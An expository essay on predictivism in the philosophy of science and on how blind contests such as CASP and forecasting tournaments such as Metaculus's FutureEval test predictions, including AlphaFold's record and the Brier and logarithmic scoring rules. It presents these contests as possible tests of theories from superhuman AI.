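# Blind prediction contests, forecasting tournaments and preregistration as tests of theories from superhuman AI

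## Why would it matter that a prediction came before the data?

A blind prediction is one that its author commits to while the answer is unavailable, either because someone is withholding it or because it does not exist yet. For example, in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994, research groups predict the shapes of molecules before the measured structures become public. In forecasting tournaments, participants assign probabilities to future events, and the organisers later score the forecasts. Preregistration means filing a dated public record of a hypothesis and the planned experiment and analysis before seeing the data.

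Blind prediction contests, forecasting tournaments and preregistration all rest on the assumption that a prediction made before the data are seen is worth more than an explanation offered afterwards. Philosophers of science have argued over that assumption since the 1840s. It matters for AI because AI systems may produce theories whose supporting arguments people cannot judge, and a record of successful predictions might then be the best evidence people have.

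### Prediction, accommodation and novelty

A theory accommodates data when its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data when it fits them without having been designed to (Dellsén 2025, *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*). Predictivism is the view that data support a theory more strongly when the theory predicted them than when it accommodated them.

Predictivism grew out of a worry about hypotheses concerning things nobody can observe. An ingenious person can adjust such a hypothesis to fit almost any facts, so a good fit proves little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell answered that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance, so a theory that does so must be true. Predictivism can leave open whether he was right, because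 it requires only the weaker claim that a successful prediction supports a theory more than a fit to known data does.

Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, two twentieth-century philosophers of science, held that a prediction counted because it came before the data. Data have temporal novelty if they became known only after someone had stated the theory. Einstein's general theory of relativity, for example, implied that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers first measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, some years after Einstein had published the theory.

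The standard objection also comes from general relativity. With each orbit, the point where Mercury is closest to the Sun shifts forward slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and astronomers had known this for decades before Einstein published his theory. If a prediction must come before the data, Einstein's theory only accommodated Mercury's motion, yet physicists took that motion as strong confirmation. The philosopher Elie Zahar pointed out this paradox in 1973 and proposed asking instead whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory. On Zahar's account, Einstein had not. Data that were not used to build a theory have use-novelty, even if they were already known. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* reports that most of the current debate relies on this notion.

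Use-novelty also has an awkward consequence, which Choi takes from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. Suppose one scientist builds a theory to fit two sets of data, and another independently arrives at the same theory using only one of them. The other set then seems to support the theory for the scientist who didn't use it but not for the one who did, although the theory and the evidence are the same. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that support should depend on what went on in somebody's head.

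### Peter, Adel and 99 coin flips

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, uses a thought experiment to give an influential explanation of why prediction might matter. It involves two people, whom Choi names Peter and Adel. Peter writes down predictions for 100 flips of an ordinary coin before anyone tosses it. The first 99 flips produce a random-looking jumble of heads and tails that matches his list exactly. Adel watches those 99 flips, reports them correctly, and then guesses the next one. Both say that flip 100 will be heads.

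Adel and Peter have now asserted the same 100 outcomes, and the first 99 are known to be right. Yet the people Maher asked gave Adel's prediction of the last outcome a probability of about one half and Peter's a probability near one.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the difference comes from. Maher simplifies by supposing that a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than guessing. Let r be the probability, before any flips, that Peter has a perfect method. A perfect method gets all 99 flips right with certainty, while a guesser does so with probability (1/2)^99, or about 1.6 in a million million million million million. After 99 successes, the probability that Peter's method is perfect is

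r / [ r + (1 − r) × (1/2)^99 ].

Even if r is only one in a billion billion, the formula gives a result that falls short of 1 by less than two parts in a trillion. Adel's 99 matches don't change r, because anyone can read back a list, so the matches were certain whether or not Adel has a gift for calling coins. The chance that the next call is right is the probability of a perfect method plus half the probability of guesswork. That is almost 1 for Peter and barely above 1/2 for Adel.

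The order of events matters here because it tells an onlooker something about the method, which in turn lends credibility to the method's next output. Maher says the order is irrelevant if the onlooker already knows that the method is perfect or worthless, because a run of successes then adds nothing. The argument also fails if the choice of set-up depends on the answer. Maher imagines an experimenter who tosses the coin in private beforehand and shows Adel the first 99 results only if the hundredth was heads. The fact that Adel saw the data is then itself evidence that the hundredth toss was heads. Anyone who designs a prediction contest faces the same hazard when choosing the questions.

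Maher finds the same pattern in the history of chemistry. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table of 1871 arranged 62 elements, and from its gaps he described three undiscovered ones in detail. Chemists were sceptical at first, but after they found gallium and later scandium, both matching his descriptions, they became much more confident in the third prediction. Maher argues that going from 62 known elements to 64 added far too little evidence to explain this change, unless the successes had vindicated Mendeleev's method. However, Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, judge it still unclear how far the new elements persuaded chemists and how far the table's orderly treatment of familiar ones did.

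In 2001 the philosopher Marc Lange changed one detail of the coin story, making the 99 flips alternate strictly between heads and tails. Peter still predicts them and Adel still only watches, and each then predicts that the next flip will continue the pattern. Hardly anyone would trust Adel less than Peter. Lange argues that a random-looking list is probably an arbitrary conjunction, a string of unconnected claims, so the truth of the first 99 gives no reason to believe the hundredth. Peter's success in predicting such a list is a sign that something hidden connects the claims, whereas anyone can see the connection when the flips alternate.

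Calculating the odds gives the same result. A bystander could have framed the hypothesis "Something makes this coin alternate" before the first toss and given it some small probability. Seeing 99 alternating flips then raises its odds enormously, no matter who foresaw them. For the jumbled sequence, no such hypothesis was available beforehand, and Adel could get one only by copying down the results. So Peter's foresight was valuable because onlookers could not see why flip 100 should follow from the rest.

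### Strong and weak predictivism

Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself. In its most extreme version, which the philosopher Ronald Giere defended, data used to build a theory give it no support, because they could not have refuted it. Douglas and Magnus repeat a counterexample that shows this cannot be right in general. Marsha measures her desk with a tape measure, reads 150 centimetres, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She built her hypothesis entirely from the measurement, and the measurement supports it very well.

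Most defenders therefore hold weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction is a sign of some other good quality, but they disagree about which one. Maher thinks it is a reliable method, and Lange thinks it is a theory whose parts belong together. For Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, it is the severity of the test, meaning how likely the test was to expose the claim as false if it was false. Peter Lipton thought it was the absence of fudging, since a theorist who does not yet know an awkward result has no reason to adjust the theory to fit it. For example, chemists once held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight.

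### Overfitting

Lipton's idea has a more exact version in statistics. All measurements contain error, so a theory that matches them perfectly has probably matched the errors too. This is called overfitting, and it leads to bad predictions.

A small example shows how much a closer fit to existing data can worsen a prediction. Suppose y is always twice x, and four measurements, each off by up to half a unit, give y = 0.3, 1.6, 4.5 and 5.7 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best straight line misses every point slightly. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers where the line has two, passes through all four points exactly. At x = 4, where the true value is 8, the line gives 7.8 and the cubic gives 1.9.

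Statisticians have ways of catching this without waiting for a fifth measurement. The Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) estimates how accurately a model will predict by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting curve gives to the data, and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters:

AIC score = log Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − k.

If the typical measurement error in the example is 0.4, the cubic gains about 1.7 on the first term for its perfect fit but loses 2 on the second for its extra parameters, so the line scores slightly better.

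Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a defective method only when it lacks a safeguard against overfitting. In their example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Penny Predictor forms her theory from part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator has all the data before she starts. If an outsider can see both theories and compute their AIC scores, the outsider can judge the theories by those scores, and it makes no difference who predicted what. If the outsider cannot see the theories, or does not know how the two women arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and there is no comparable evidence for Annie.

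The example relies on the rule that simpler models predict better, which modern machine learning has cast doubt on. *What is overfitting (2021)* connects the predictivism debate with the finding that a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new cases, which researchers call benign overfitting. Where this happens, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how a model will perform, and testing it on new data becomes more important.

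### The case against giving weight to order

John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and was surprised that scientists cared about them. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the reasoning for this view in his 1921 treatise on probability. A person who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some reason for proposing it, and that reason and the data together make a stronger case than the data alone. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it first adds nothing to the case.

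Colin Howson later put the argument in terms of probabilities. He compared two general theories that are equally probable at the outset. One implies the observation without adjustment. The other contains an adjustable number, which its author sets by looking at the observation. The version with the number filled in is more specific than the general theory it came from, so it was less probable to begin with, and it ends up no more probable than its rival. The predicting theory tends to come out ahead because it started out more probable than the fitted version, not because its prediction came before the data.

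John Worrall reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that it makes no difference to confirmation whether the theory or the evidence came first, and that Maher's account is essentially a clumsier form of Worrall's. He thinks it matters instead whether the theory needed the data to fix one of its free parameters. For example, Mars sometimes appears to reverse its course across the sky. This follows almost directly from Copernicus's theory, in which the Earth goes round the Sun and sometimes overtakes Mars. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add an extra circle to the planet's path and adjust it until it fitted. Worrall thinks the reversal supports Copernicus's theory even though people had observed it for many centuries before Copernicus.

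The most thorough recent critic is Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*. Syrjänen accepts that investors should prefer a fund manager with a long record of correct forecasts to one who only claims to have a theory about past prices. But those investors haven't seen either manager's theory, and the manager without a record may not have one, whereas scientists publish their theories. Syrjänen compares two geologists who both theorize that a certain event makes an earthquake more likely. One derives the theory from accepted geology and then checks it against worldwide records, while the other notices the pattern in the records and then finds the geology that explains it. When everyone can examine the theory, the records and the geology, Syrjänen sees no reason to trust either geologist more.

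Syrjänen also warns that if many researchers test bold hypotheses, few of the hypotheses are true, and journals print mainly the successes, then much of the published record of successful prediction is luck. One estimate that Syrjänen cites is that 20% of tested effects in cognitive psychology and 9% in social psychology are real. This is a serious objection to trusting published predictions, but it is more an objection to hiding failures than to predicting. Maher's argument requires the whole record anyway. As Choi observes, a method's reliability is the proportion of true theories among all those it has produced, and a person who sees only the successes will overrate it. A contest or registry that also records the failures partly answers the objection.

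Dellsén goes further and argues that accommodation has an advantage. Scientists who are still looking for a hypothesis to fit the data have much less motive to doctor them than scientists who have staked their reputations on a prediction that fails. This argument is sound when the same people make the prediction and collect the data, but much weaker when a separate laboratory holds the answer.

### What a date can stand in for

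The critics show only that knowing whether a prediction came before the data is redundant for someone who can examine the theory, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them. Douglas and Magnus reply that working scientists are never in that position. Outsiders can usually establish whether a prediction came before the data, but seldom whether a theorist used data that had already been published. Philosophers still disagree about whether Einstein used Mercury's orbit to develop general relativity, and few theorists have had their work examined as closely as his.

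Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, uses this to argue for temporal novelty. The people who must assess a theory see little of how it was built, so they can't tell by inspecting it whether it was tailored to a known result. They can rule that out if the result did not yet exist. Schindler also asked 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers which is better evidence for a theory, new phenomena that it correctly predicted or known ones that it explains. Of the natural scientists, 54.7% chose new phenomena, as did the same share of the philosophers. Only 36.4% of the social scientists did, and more of them said that the two count the same.

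The date of a prediction is useful only if it shows that the predictor made it before seeing the data. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who gathers evidence in secret, fits a theory to it, and then publicly predicts the result she already has. Her prediction comes before the data are published, but it is worthless as a test. Some safeguard other than the predictor's word must keep her from seeing the result in advance, and contests, tournaments and preregistration differ mainly in which safeguard they use.

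CASP withholds the answer from predictors. The laboratory may already know the structure of the molecule, but the predictors cannot have used it unless something leaked. Forecasting tournaments use events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up or leak the outcome. Preregistration relies on a filed plan, which is weaker protection because the registry's timestamp cannot rule out that the researcher already had the data. Choi notes that some researchers preregister after they know the results.

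These arrangements were made for human scientists, whose colleagues can usually follow the argument for a theory even if they cannot reconstruct its origins. Here, a superhuman AI is one whose theories in some field people cannot reliably judge by reading the arguments for them. A system could be superhuman in one field and mediocre in another. Publishing such a theory does not help much, because its readers, like the investors, would still have only the track record to go by. They would also be unsure how reliable the system's method is, and on Maher's analysis, successful predictions carry the most information when people are unsure of this.

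Syrjänen allows an exception for such cases. Climate models contain adjustable numbers that scientists tune to past records, and the models are so complex that nobody can tell whether a good match comes from correct physics or from errors that cancel out. Success on data that was not used in the tuning is then some evidence for the model. Syrjänen considers this evidence modest, because the modellers still do not know why the model succeeded, and a model tuned to today's level of carbon dioxide may fail at a higher one. The same doubt would apply to an AI's theory that nobody understands if someone used it outside the conditions of the test.

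Climate modellers know which records they tuned their model to, but an AI trained on nearly all published data might have drawn on any of it, and its training leaves no list of which findings shaped a given theory. Zahar could argue from what Einstein wrote, and answering Worrall's question about what a theory needed takes experts who can follow its derivation. For the AI's theory we have neither a comparable written record nor such experts, so nobody can show that a published result is use-novel, however striking the fit. The theory can still be tested, but only against results the AI could not have read because their owners have withheld them or nobody has made the observation yet.

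## How does CASP keep the answers from predictors, and what has it shown?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take years. Researchers have therefore spent decades writing programs that calculate the shape from the sequence. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, co-founded CASP to find out which of these programs worked. Chen points out in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that the problem suited a contest because a predicted structure either matches the measured one or does not.

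### From an unpublished structure to a score

CASP is possible because laboratories usually know a structure for weeks or months before they publish it. They find structures mainly by X-ray crystallography, cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which images frozen molecules with an electron beam, and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which records radio signals from atomic nuclei. Before each round, CASP asks these laboratories for structures they have just solved or are about to solve, and each molecule it accepts becomes a target.

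For CASP17, the 2026 round, CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* required laboratories to withhold each structure for at least four weeks. They could not post a preprint, an abstract or a picture of it until predictions closed. A laboratory could also tick a box when depositing its structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures, to keep the entry closed for eight weeks. In return, CASP invites the laboratories to co-author papers in a special journal issue, according to the *Call for Targets* published by wwPDB, which manages the archive.

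The organisers release the sequences between late April and the end of July. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, fully automatic servers have 72 hours to respond to a typical target, and teams of human experts have two weeks. A team may submit up to five models of each structure. Many proteins consist of several chains. The organisers at first withhold the number of copies of each chain, because a researcher studying a new protein may not know it either. They later release the target again with these numbers included.

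The laboratories hand over their measured coordinates by the start of September, and independent assessors compare the models with these measurements. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the part of the contest they judge and bars entrants from contacting them directly. Assessors can introduce new measures, but where possible they also apply those of the previous round, so that a change of measure isn't mistaken for progress. Each team must describe its method in an abstract if it wants recognition, but the assessors score only the coordinates, so they judge a program whose workings nobody understands by the same standard as one that follows textbook physics.

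### Leaks

Leakage occurs when information about the answer reaches predictors before they have committed to a prediction. On 4 June 2026 the organisers released target M1370, a complex of RNA and protein. CASP's *Target List* (2026) records that they cancelled it the next day, two days before the first deadline, because another research group had released a structure. The PDB archive itself once caused a leak, during an offshoot of the main contest called CASP ROLL. In *Fourth CASP ROLL target R0004 has been cancelled*, beta_helix, a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, passed on the organisers' message that the PDB had released the structure a week early.

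Once a structure is public, nobody can tell which entrants have seen it, so the organisers have to drop the target. They can do this only for leaks they notice, and a private tip from a laboratory to a friend might leave no trace. But one tip would barely change the friend's overall score. The 2024 round, CASP16, had 101 targets from 56 experimental groups. If a team learned one answer and raised its score on that target from 40 to 100, its average over all 101 would rise by about 0.6 points, so it would need informants in dozens of laboratories to fake a good record.

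CASP cannot withhold every structure that resembles a target's. If the PDB already holds the structure of a related protein, predictors may use it as a template, which is legitimate but makes the target easier. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' overview of CASP16, describes this problem for molecules that switch between several shapes. The PDB held shapes similar to those of these targets, so the assessors could not easily judge whether a good model had drawn on one of them.

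### The score

The main score for a single protein is the GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts how many residues, the amino-acid units of the chain, lie close to where they should be. It does this for four distances: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues sit a little under 4 ångströms apart. The score is the mean of the four percentages:

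GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

If a model places 60% of the residues within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, its GDT_TS is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82. Chen describes models that score in the 20s and 30s as nothing like the real structure.

A few badly placed residues can sharply raise the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), the usual way to average the errors and a simpler measure than GDT_TS. Suppose a model of a 100-residue protein places 95 residues to within half an ångström and misplaces a loose end of 5 residues by 20 ångströms. Its RMSD is 4.5 ångströms, which suggests a poor model. Its GDT_TS is 95, which better describes a model that is nearly all correct.

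### The record from 1994 to 2026

For most of CASP's history, progress was slow. Chen puts typical scores before 2020 in the 30s to 50s, which fits the harder targets, those without a good template. In those years the contest was useful mainly for exposing methods that didn't work. Moult told Chen that researchers would have pursued some fashionable methods for years if CASP had not clearly shown they were duds.

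In 2018 the London laboratory DeepMind entered a program called AlphaFold in CASP13. A competitor's account, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, describes a comfortable lead over the second-placed group on proteins with novel folds. CASP13 was also the first round in which predictors got the overall fold of most proteins right, according to wwPDB.

AlphaFold2 followed in 2020. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it had a mean GDT_TS of 88 over 96 targets, with a typical error of about 1.5 ångströms along the protein's backbone. CASP announced that, for many proteins, the program's accuracy was comparable to that of laboratory experiments.

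A chain of a few hundred residues could take an astronomical number of shapes, so AlphaFold2 could not have achieved its results on 96 targets by guessing, just as Peter could not have guessed 99 coin flips in Maher's story. Its record is therefore strong evidence that it will do well on similar proteins, even though it came with no theory of how proteins fold.

In 2022 the same technology greatly improved predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together. Assessors score these predictions on the contacts between chains, combining the share of real contacts that a model includes with the share of its contacts that are real. By 2024 the best models averaged about 0.8 out of 1.

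CASP16, held in 2024, drew 110 research groups, and most of the successful ones had built on some version of AlphaFold. The best scores for single proteins had risen slightly between 2020 and 2022 and then hardly changed, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 in the meantime. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the measurements, not of the programs. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, likewise consider the problem largely solved for single proteins. The remaining difficulties were mostly with large proteins. Of the 21 proteins or parts of proteins on which nobody reached a score of 90, all but three came from targets of at least 500 residues.

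Predictions for other molecules were much worse. Antibodies are immune system proteins that bind to a foreign molecule, the antigen, and many drugs work the same way. AlphaFold relies heavily on evolutionary evidence. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related sequences reveals which residues touch. An antibody and its antigen have not evolved together, so AlphaFold lacks this evidence for them. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, over 30% of the complexes were highly challenging, especially antibody–antigen pairs, and each group got only about a quarter of these right. One team did noticeably better on antibodies by combining AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method of fitting molecules together, but its scores were still poor on three of eight targets.

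RNA was even harder to predict. Across the 42 RNA targets, almost every model made without a template was inaccurate. Deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold, did no better than traditional methods. Models usually reproduced the standard base pairs that hold RNA's double helices together but missed the irregular pairs that shape the rest. For one target, the best model contained none of the six irregular pairs that experimenters observed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of examples to learn from, since the PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

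These failures show the limits of what the 2020 result proved. A good record is evidence that a method works on the kinds of case the contest sampled, and even a closely related problem, such as predicting RNA structures, can fall outside them. Nobody could have inferred those limits from AlphaFold2's scores on single proteins.

The contest can also help show why predictions fail. In the 2024 round, entrants predicted how drug-like molecules sit in a protein and, separately, how tightly they bind. AlphaFold3, which the assessors ran as a control, beat every entrant on position, with a median error just over 1 ångström. Predictions of binding strength were poor, with a rank correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering). The assessors then gave entrants the measured structures and asked them to predict binding strength again. The predictions did not improve, so wrong positions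 could not have been the main problem.

CASP also checks whether programs can judge their own accuracy. In 2024 one team supplied about 8,000 models of each of many targets, and entrants tried to pick the most accurate. For single proteins, the best independent methods typically chose a model about 0.05 worse than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing by AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates gave a model only about 0.02 worse. People can use such a test to learn how far to trust a program's confidence in its answer, even if they can't follow how it reached that answer.

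The organisers focused CASP17 on the weak areas and gave immune complexes their own category. CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups during the season. The assessors' results were scheduled for 29 November 2026, the day before the conference opened in Rome. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) list several first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their models. The report relies on the supercomputing centre for its information and gives ranks without scores. Going by the 2024 results, a team could come first on immune complexes and still get most of the hard ones wrong, so we can't tell from the ranks whether the plateau has ended.

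### When the reference is less accurate than the prediction

A prediction's score also depends on how accurate the measured structure is. Three of the 2020 targets had reference structures from NMR, and AlphaFold2 scored about 90 on one, 67 on another and 47 on the third. Huang and colleagues investigated whether the lower scores came from errors in the predictions or in the reference structures.

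An NMR experiment on a protein produces a list of signals, or peaks, each indicating that two hydrogen atoms lie within roughly 5 ångströms of each other. Many hydrogens give nearly identical signals, so someone has to work out which pair caused each peak. Software then searches for shapes that fit the resulting distances. The published structure is therefore an interpretation of the peaks, and a mistake in assigning them carries over into it.

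Huang and colleagues therefore compared the predictions with the peaks themselves. For any model, recall (R) is the share of observed peaks that the model can account for, and precision (P) is the share of the model's short distances between hydrogens for which a peak exists. They combine the two as F = 2RP / (R + P) and then rescale the result:

DP = (F of the model − F of a random chain) / (F of an ideal structure − F of a random chain).

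A model with a DP score of 0 is no better than a randomly coiled chain, and a score of 1 is the best the data allow. Accurate models generally score above 0.60.

| Target | AlphaFold2's GDT_TS | Best DP score of the reference | Best DP score of any prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1055 | 90 | 0.58 | 0.63 (AlphaFold2) |
| T1029, original reference | 47 | 0.27 | 0.57 (another group) |
| T1029, revised reference and peak list | 90 | 0.69 | 0.67 (AlphaFold2) |
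| T1027 | 67 | 0.68 | 0.58 (AlphaFold2) |

T1055 is part of a protein that the vaccinia virus uses to copy its DNA. AlphaFold2's prediction was nearly identical to the reference NMR structure, and its best model fitted the peaks slightly better, although it had used no NMR data. The reference had better recall, since 54 peaks agreed only with it and seven agreed only with AlphaFold2's models. AlphaFold2's models had better precision because they had fewer hydrogens close together where the experimenters had seen no peak. Huang and colleagues suspect that the software used to refine the NMR structure caused this difference.

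No group, including AlphaFold2, scored above 50 on T1029, a protein that helps a cyanobacterium regulate biofilm formation. But the reference structure fitted the peaks in the experimental spectra badly, and more than half of all submitted models fitted them better. The original experimenters had kept only peaks that they could assign with little ambiguity, which left out many real ones. Huang and colleagues, working with two of those experimenters, went back to the spectra and drew up a fuller list. They used AlphaFold2's models to help assign the peaks, then calculated a new structure from an unfolded chain. The new structure fitted the data far better than the old one, and AlphaFold2 scored 90 against it.

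If AlphaFold2 helped to produce the new reference, that last number is weaker evidence, because the two would agree partly for that reason. Other evidence doesn't depend on the new reference. Before any revision, the entrants' models already fitted the original peak list better than the original reference did. NMR also yields residual dipolar couplings, which depend on the directions of the bonds between atoms. The experimenters had used these couplings to build the original structure. AlphaFold2's models were made without them, but fitted them better for the one type of bond that could be compared, with an average misfit of 0.013 against 0.021.

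Huang and colleagues also tried their procedure on T1088, a protein from a bacterial membrane. They could not get a complete structure from AlphaFold2's models because peaks for some essential contacts were missing. The procedure evidently does not just return the model it is given.

By contrast, the reference for T1027, an enzyme that makes a small marine animal glow, fitted the peaks clearly better than AlphaFold2's models did. In the reference, a helix near the start of the chain packs into the protein's core, while in the models a helix at the far end takes its place. Other NMR data did not support AlphaFold2's version of either end. However, the protein is unusually mobile, and a few peaks agreed only with AlphaFold2's models. Huang and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis for further experiments, that a small share of the molecules may take the predicted shape some of the time.

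T1027 matters as much as the two cases that favoured AlphaFold2, because it shows that comparing both structures with the peaks can count against AlphaFold2 too. Without such a comparison, anyone who believes a program is better than the experiments can blame the reference for every bad score, and no result could show that the program was wrong. People who test a superhuman AI will be tempted to do the same whenever its prediction conflicts with an accepted result.

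A contest needs reference structures that are more accurate than the predictions it scores. If the errors of the prediction and the reference are independent, the distance between the two structures is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared errors. Suppose the reference is off by 1 ångström. A prediction that is off by 3 ångströms then appears to be off by 3.2, which is about right, but one that is off by 0.5 appears to be off by 1.1, and a perfect one by 1.0. Even a large improvement in the best predictions would hardly show in their scores, which is how Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain the plateau for single proteins. When the reference is badly wrong, as with T1029, a better prediction may even get a lower score.

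Raw measurements are a better standard for judging models because they depend on fewer decisions than a reference structure does. They can also be used when no reference structure exists. The experimenters had no final structure for T1088, so the assessors scored the models directly against the NMR data. Eight groups were given a list of possible contacts that the experimenters had derived from the data. The best model from those groups had a DP score of 0.55, while the best model from a group without the list scored 0.62.

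Data can be more or less raw, though. Someone has to decide which blips in a spectrum are peaks, and the trouble with T1029 started with that decision. Measuring the same thing twice gives a further check. In one CASP16 challenge, on the water and ions around an RNA molecule, the answer came from two independent cryo-EM studies. Their agreement showed how well a perfect prediction could be expected to score, and the entrants scored considerably lower.

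### What the contest depends on

CASP gets its answers free from laboratories that solve structures for their own research and lend them to the contest for a few weeks. Over sixteen rounds, they have supplied about 1,300. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for many years CASP's main funder, gave it $638,990 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024). Two years of funding at that rate would provide less than $13,000 for each CASP16 target, which would hardly pay for a structure that took years to solve. In a field where nobody produces such answers for other reasons, a contest's organizers would have to pay the full cost of producing them.

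As predictions improve, fewer targets are useful as tests. The organisers now advise laboratories that a structure AlphaFold3 can model well is probably not worth submitting. This keeps the contest informative about hard cases, but the average score no longer shows how well a program does on an ordinary protein. Selecting targets this way also makes rounds difficult to compare, and part of the apparent gain on complexes between 2022 and 2024 may have come from easier targets.

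A team that submits a model in May learns by the end of November how good it was, soon enough to bring a changed method to the next round. The field has also agreed on what counts as a good answer, at least for single proteins, but not yet for molecules without one fixed shape. If a model of such a molecule matches no measured shape, it may be wrong, or it may show a real shape that no experiment has yet captured.

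CASP's funding has been less secure. Its NIH grant ended on 31 May 2025. On 19 July CASP (2025) told participants that it had run into funding difficulties and that Google DeepMind had given it "a one-time unrestricted gift". DeepMind has an interest in the results, since most CASP16 entrants used its programs and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, sits on CASP's advisory board. Independent assessors still score the entries, and their reports on RNA and antibodies have been hardly flattering to deep learning. But a one-time gift is not a reliable way to fund a contest that runs every two years, particularly as DeepMind has moved on to other work. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that the company had broken up the AlphaFold team.

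## How do forecasting tournaments work, and how do AI systems fare in them?

Unlike CASP, forecasting tournaments need no laboratory to keep answers secret, because the events being forecast have not happened yet. The organisers can ask about anything that people will later be able to look up, but they have to wait for the answers. They also need a different kind of score. A predicted protein shape can be compared with the measured one, but even an excellent forecaster can usually give only a probability for a future event, and a single outcome can't show whether 70% was the right probability.

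### From a question to its resolution

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI programs (bots) compete with each other and with human professionals. The spring 2026 tournament used the procedure below, which Wilson (2026) describes in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

One question was whether, before 15 March 2026, OpenAI would file a registration statement with the US securities regulator, a step towards selling its shares to the public. Each question came with some background, the exact criteria for settling it, and fine print for awkward cases, which the writer has to foresee. For example, companies can submit a confidential draft before they file publicly, so the writer has to specify whether a draft counts.

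Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer it. The professionals had three days for each of their questions, and the bots answered it in the last 90 minutes. Nobody could change a forecast after a question closed.

Once the outcome is known, the organisers officially settle, or "resolve", the question. For example, they used the US government's energy statistics to resolve a question about the average US petrol price in April 2026 at $4.103 a gallon. They annul a question if its wording turns out not to fit what happened. In spring 2026 they annulled 30 of 327 questions.

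Forecasting questions can also be resolved incorrectly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. When some of the same researchers had an AI search tool resolve questions automatically, it got 1% to 5% of them wrong.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p that a forecaster gave an event and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

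Brier score = (p − y)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The expected Brier score is

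q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reported probability affects only the first term, which is zero only if p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging worsens the expected score. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9.

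This severity means that a few wrong resolutions can greatly worsen a forecaster's score. Suppose the organisers resolve 2% of questions wrongly. A forecaster who knows every answer and always gives it 99.99% loses an average of 0.18 per question, nearly all of it on the wrongly resolved ones. Someone with the same knowledge who never goes above 98% loses 0.10. When some resolutions are wrong, the rule can therefore reward forecasters for reporting less confidence than they have.

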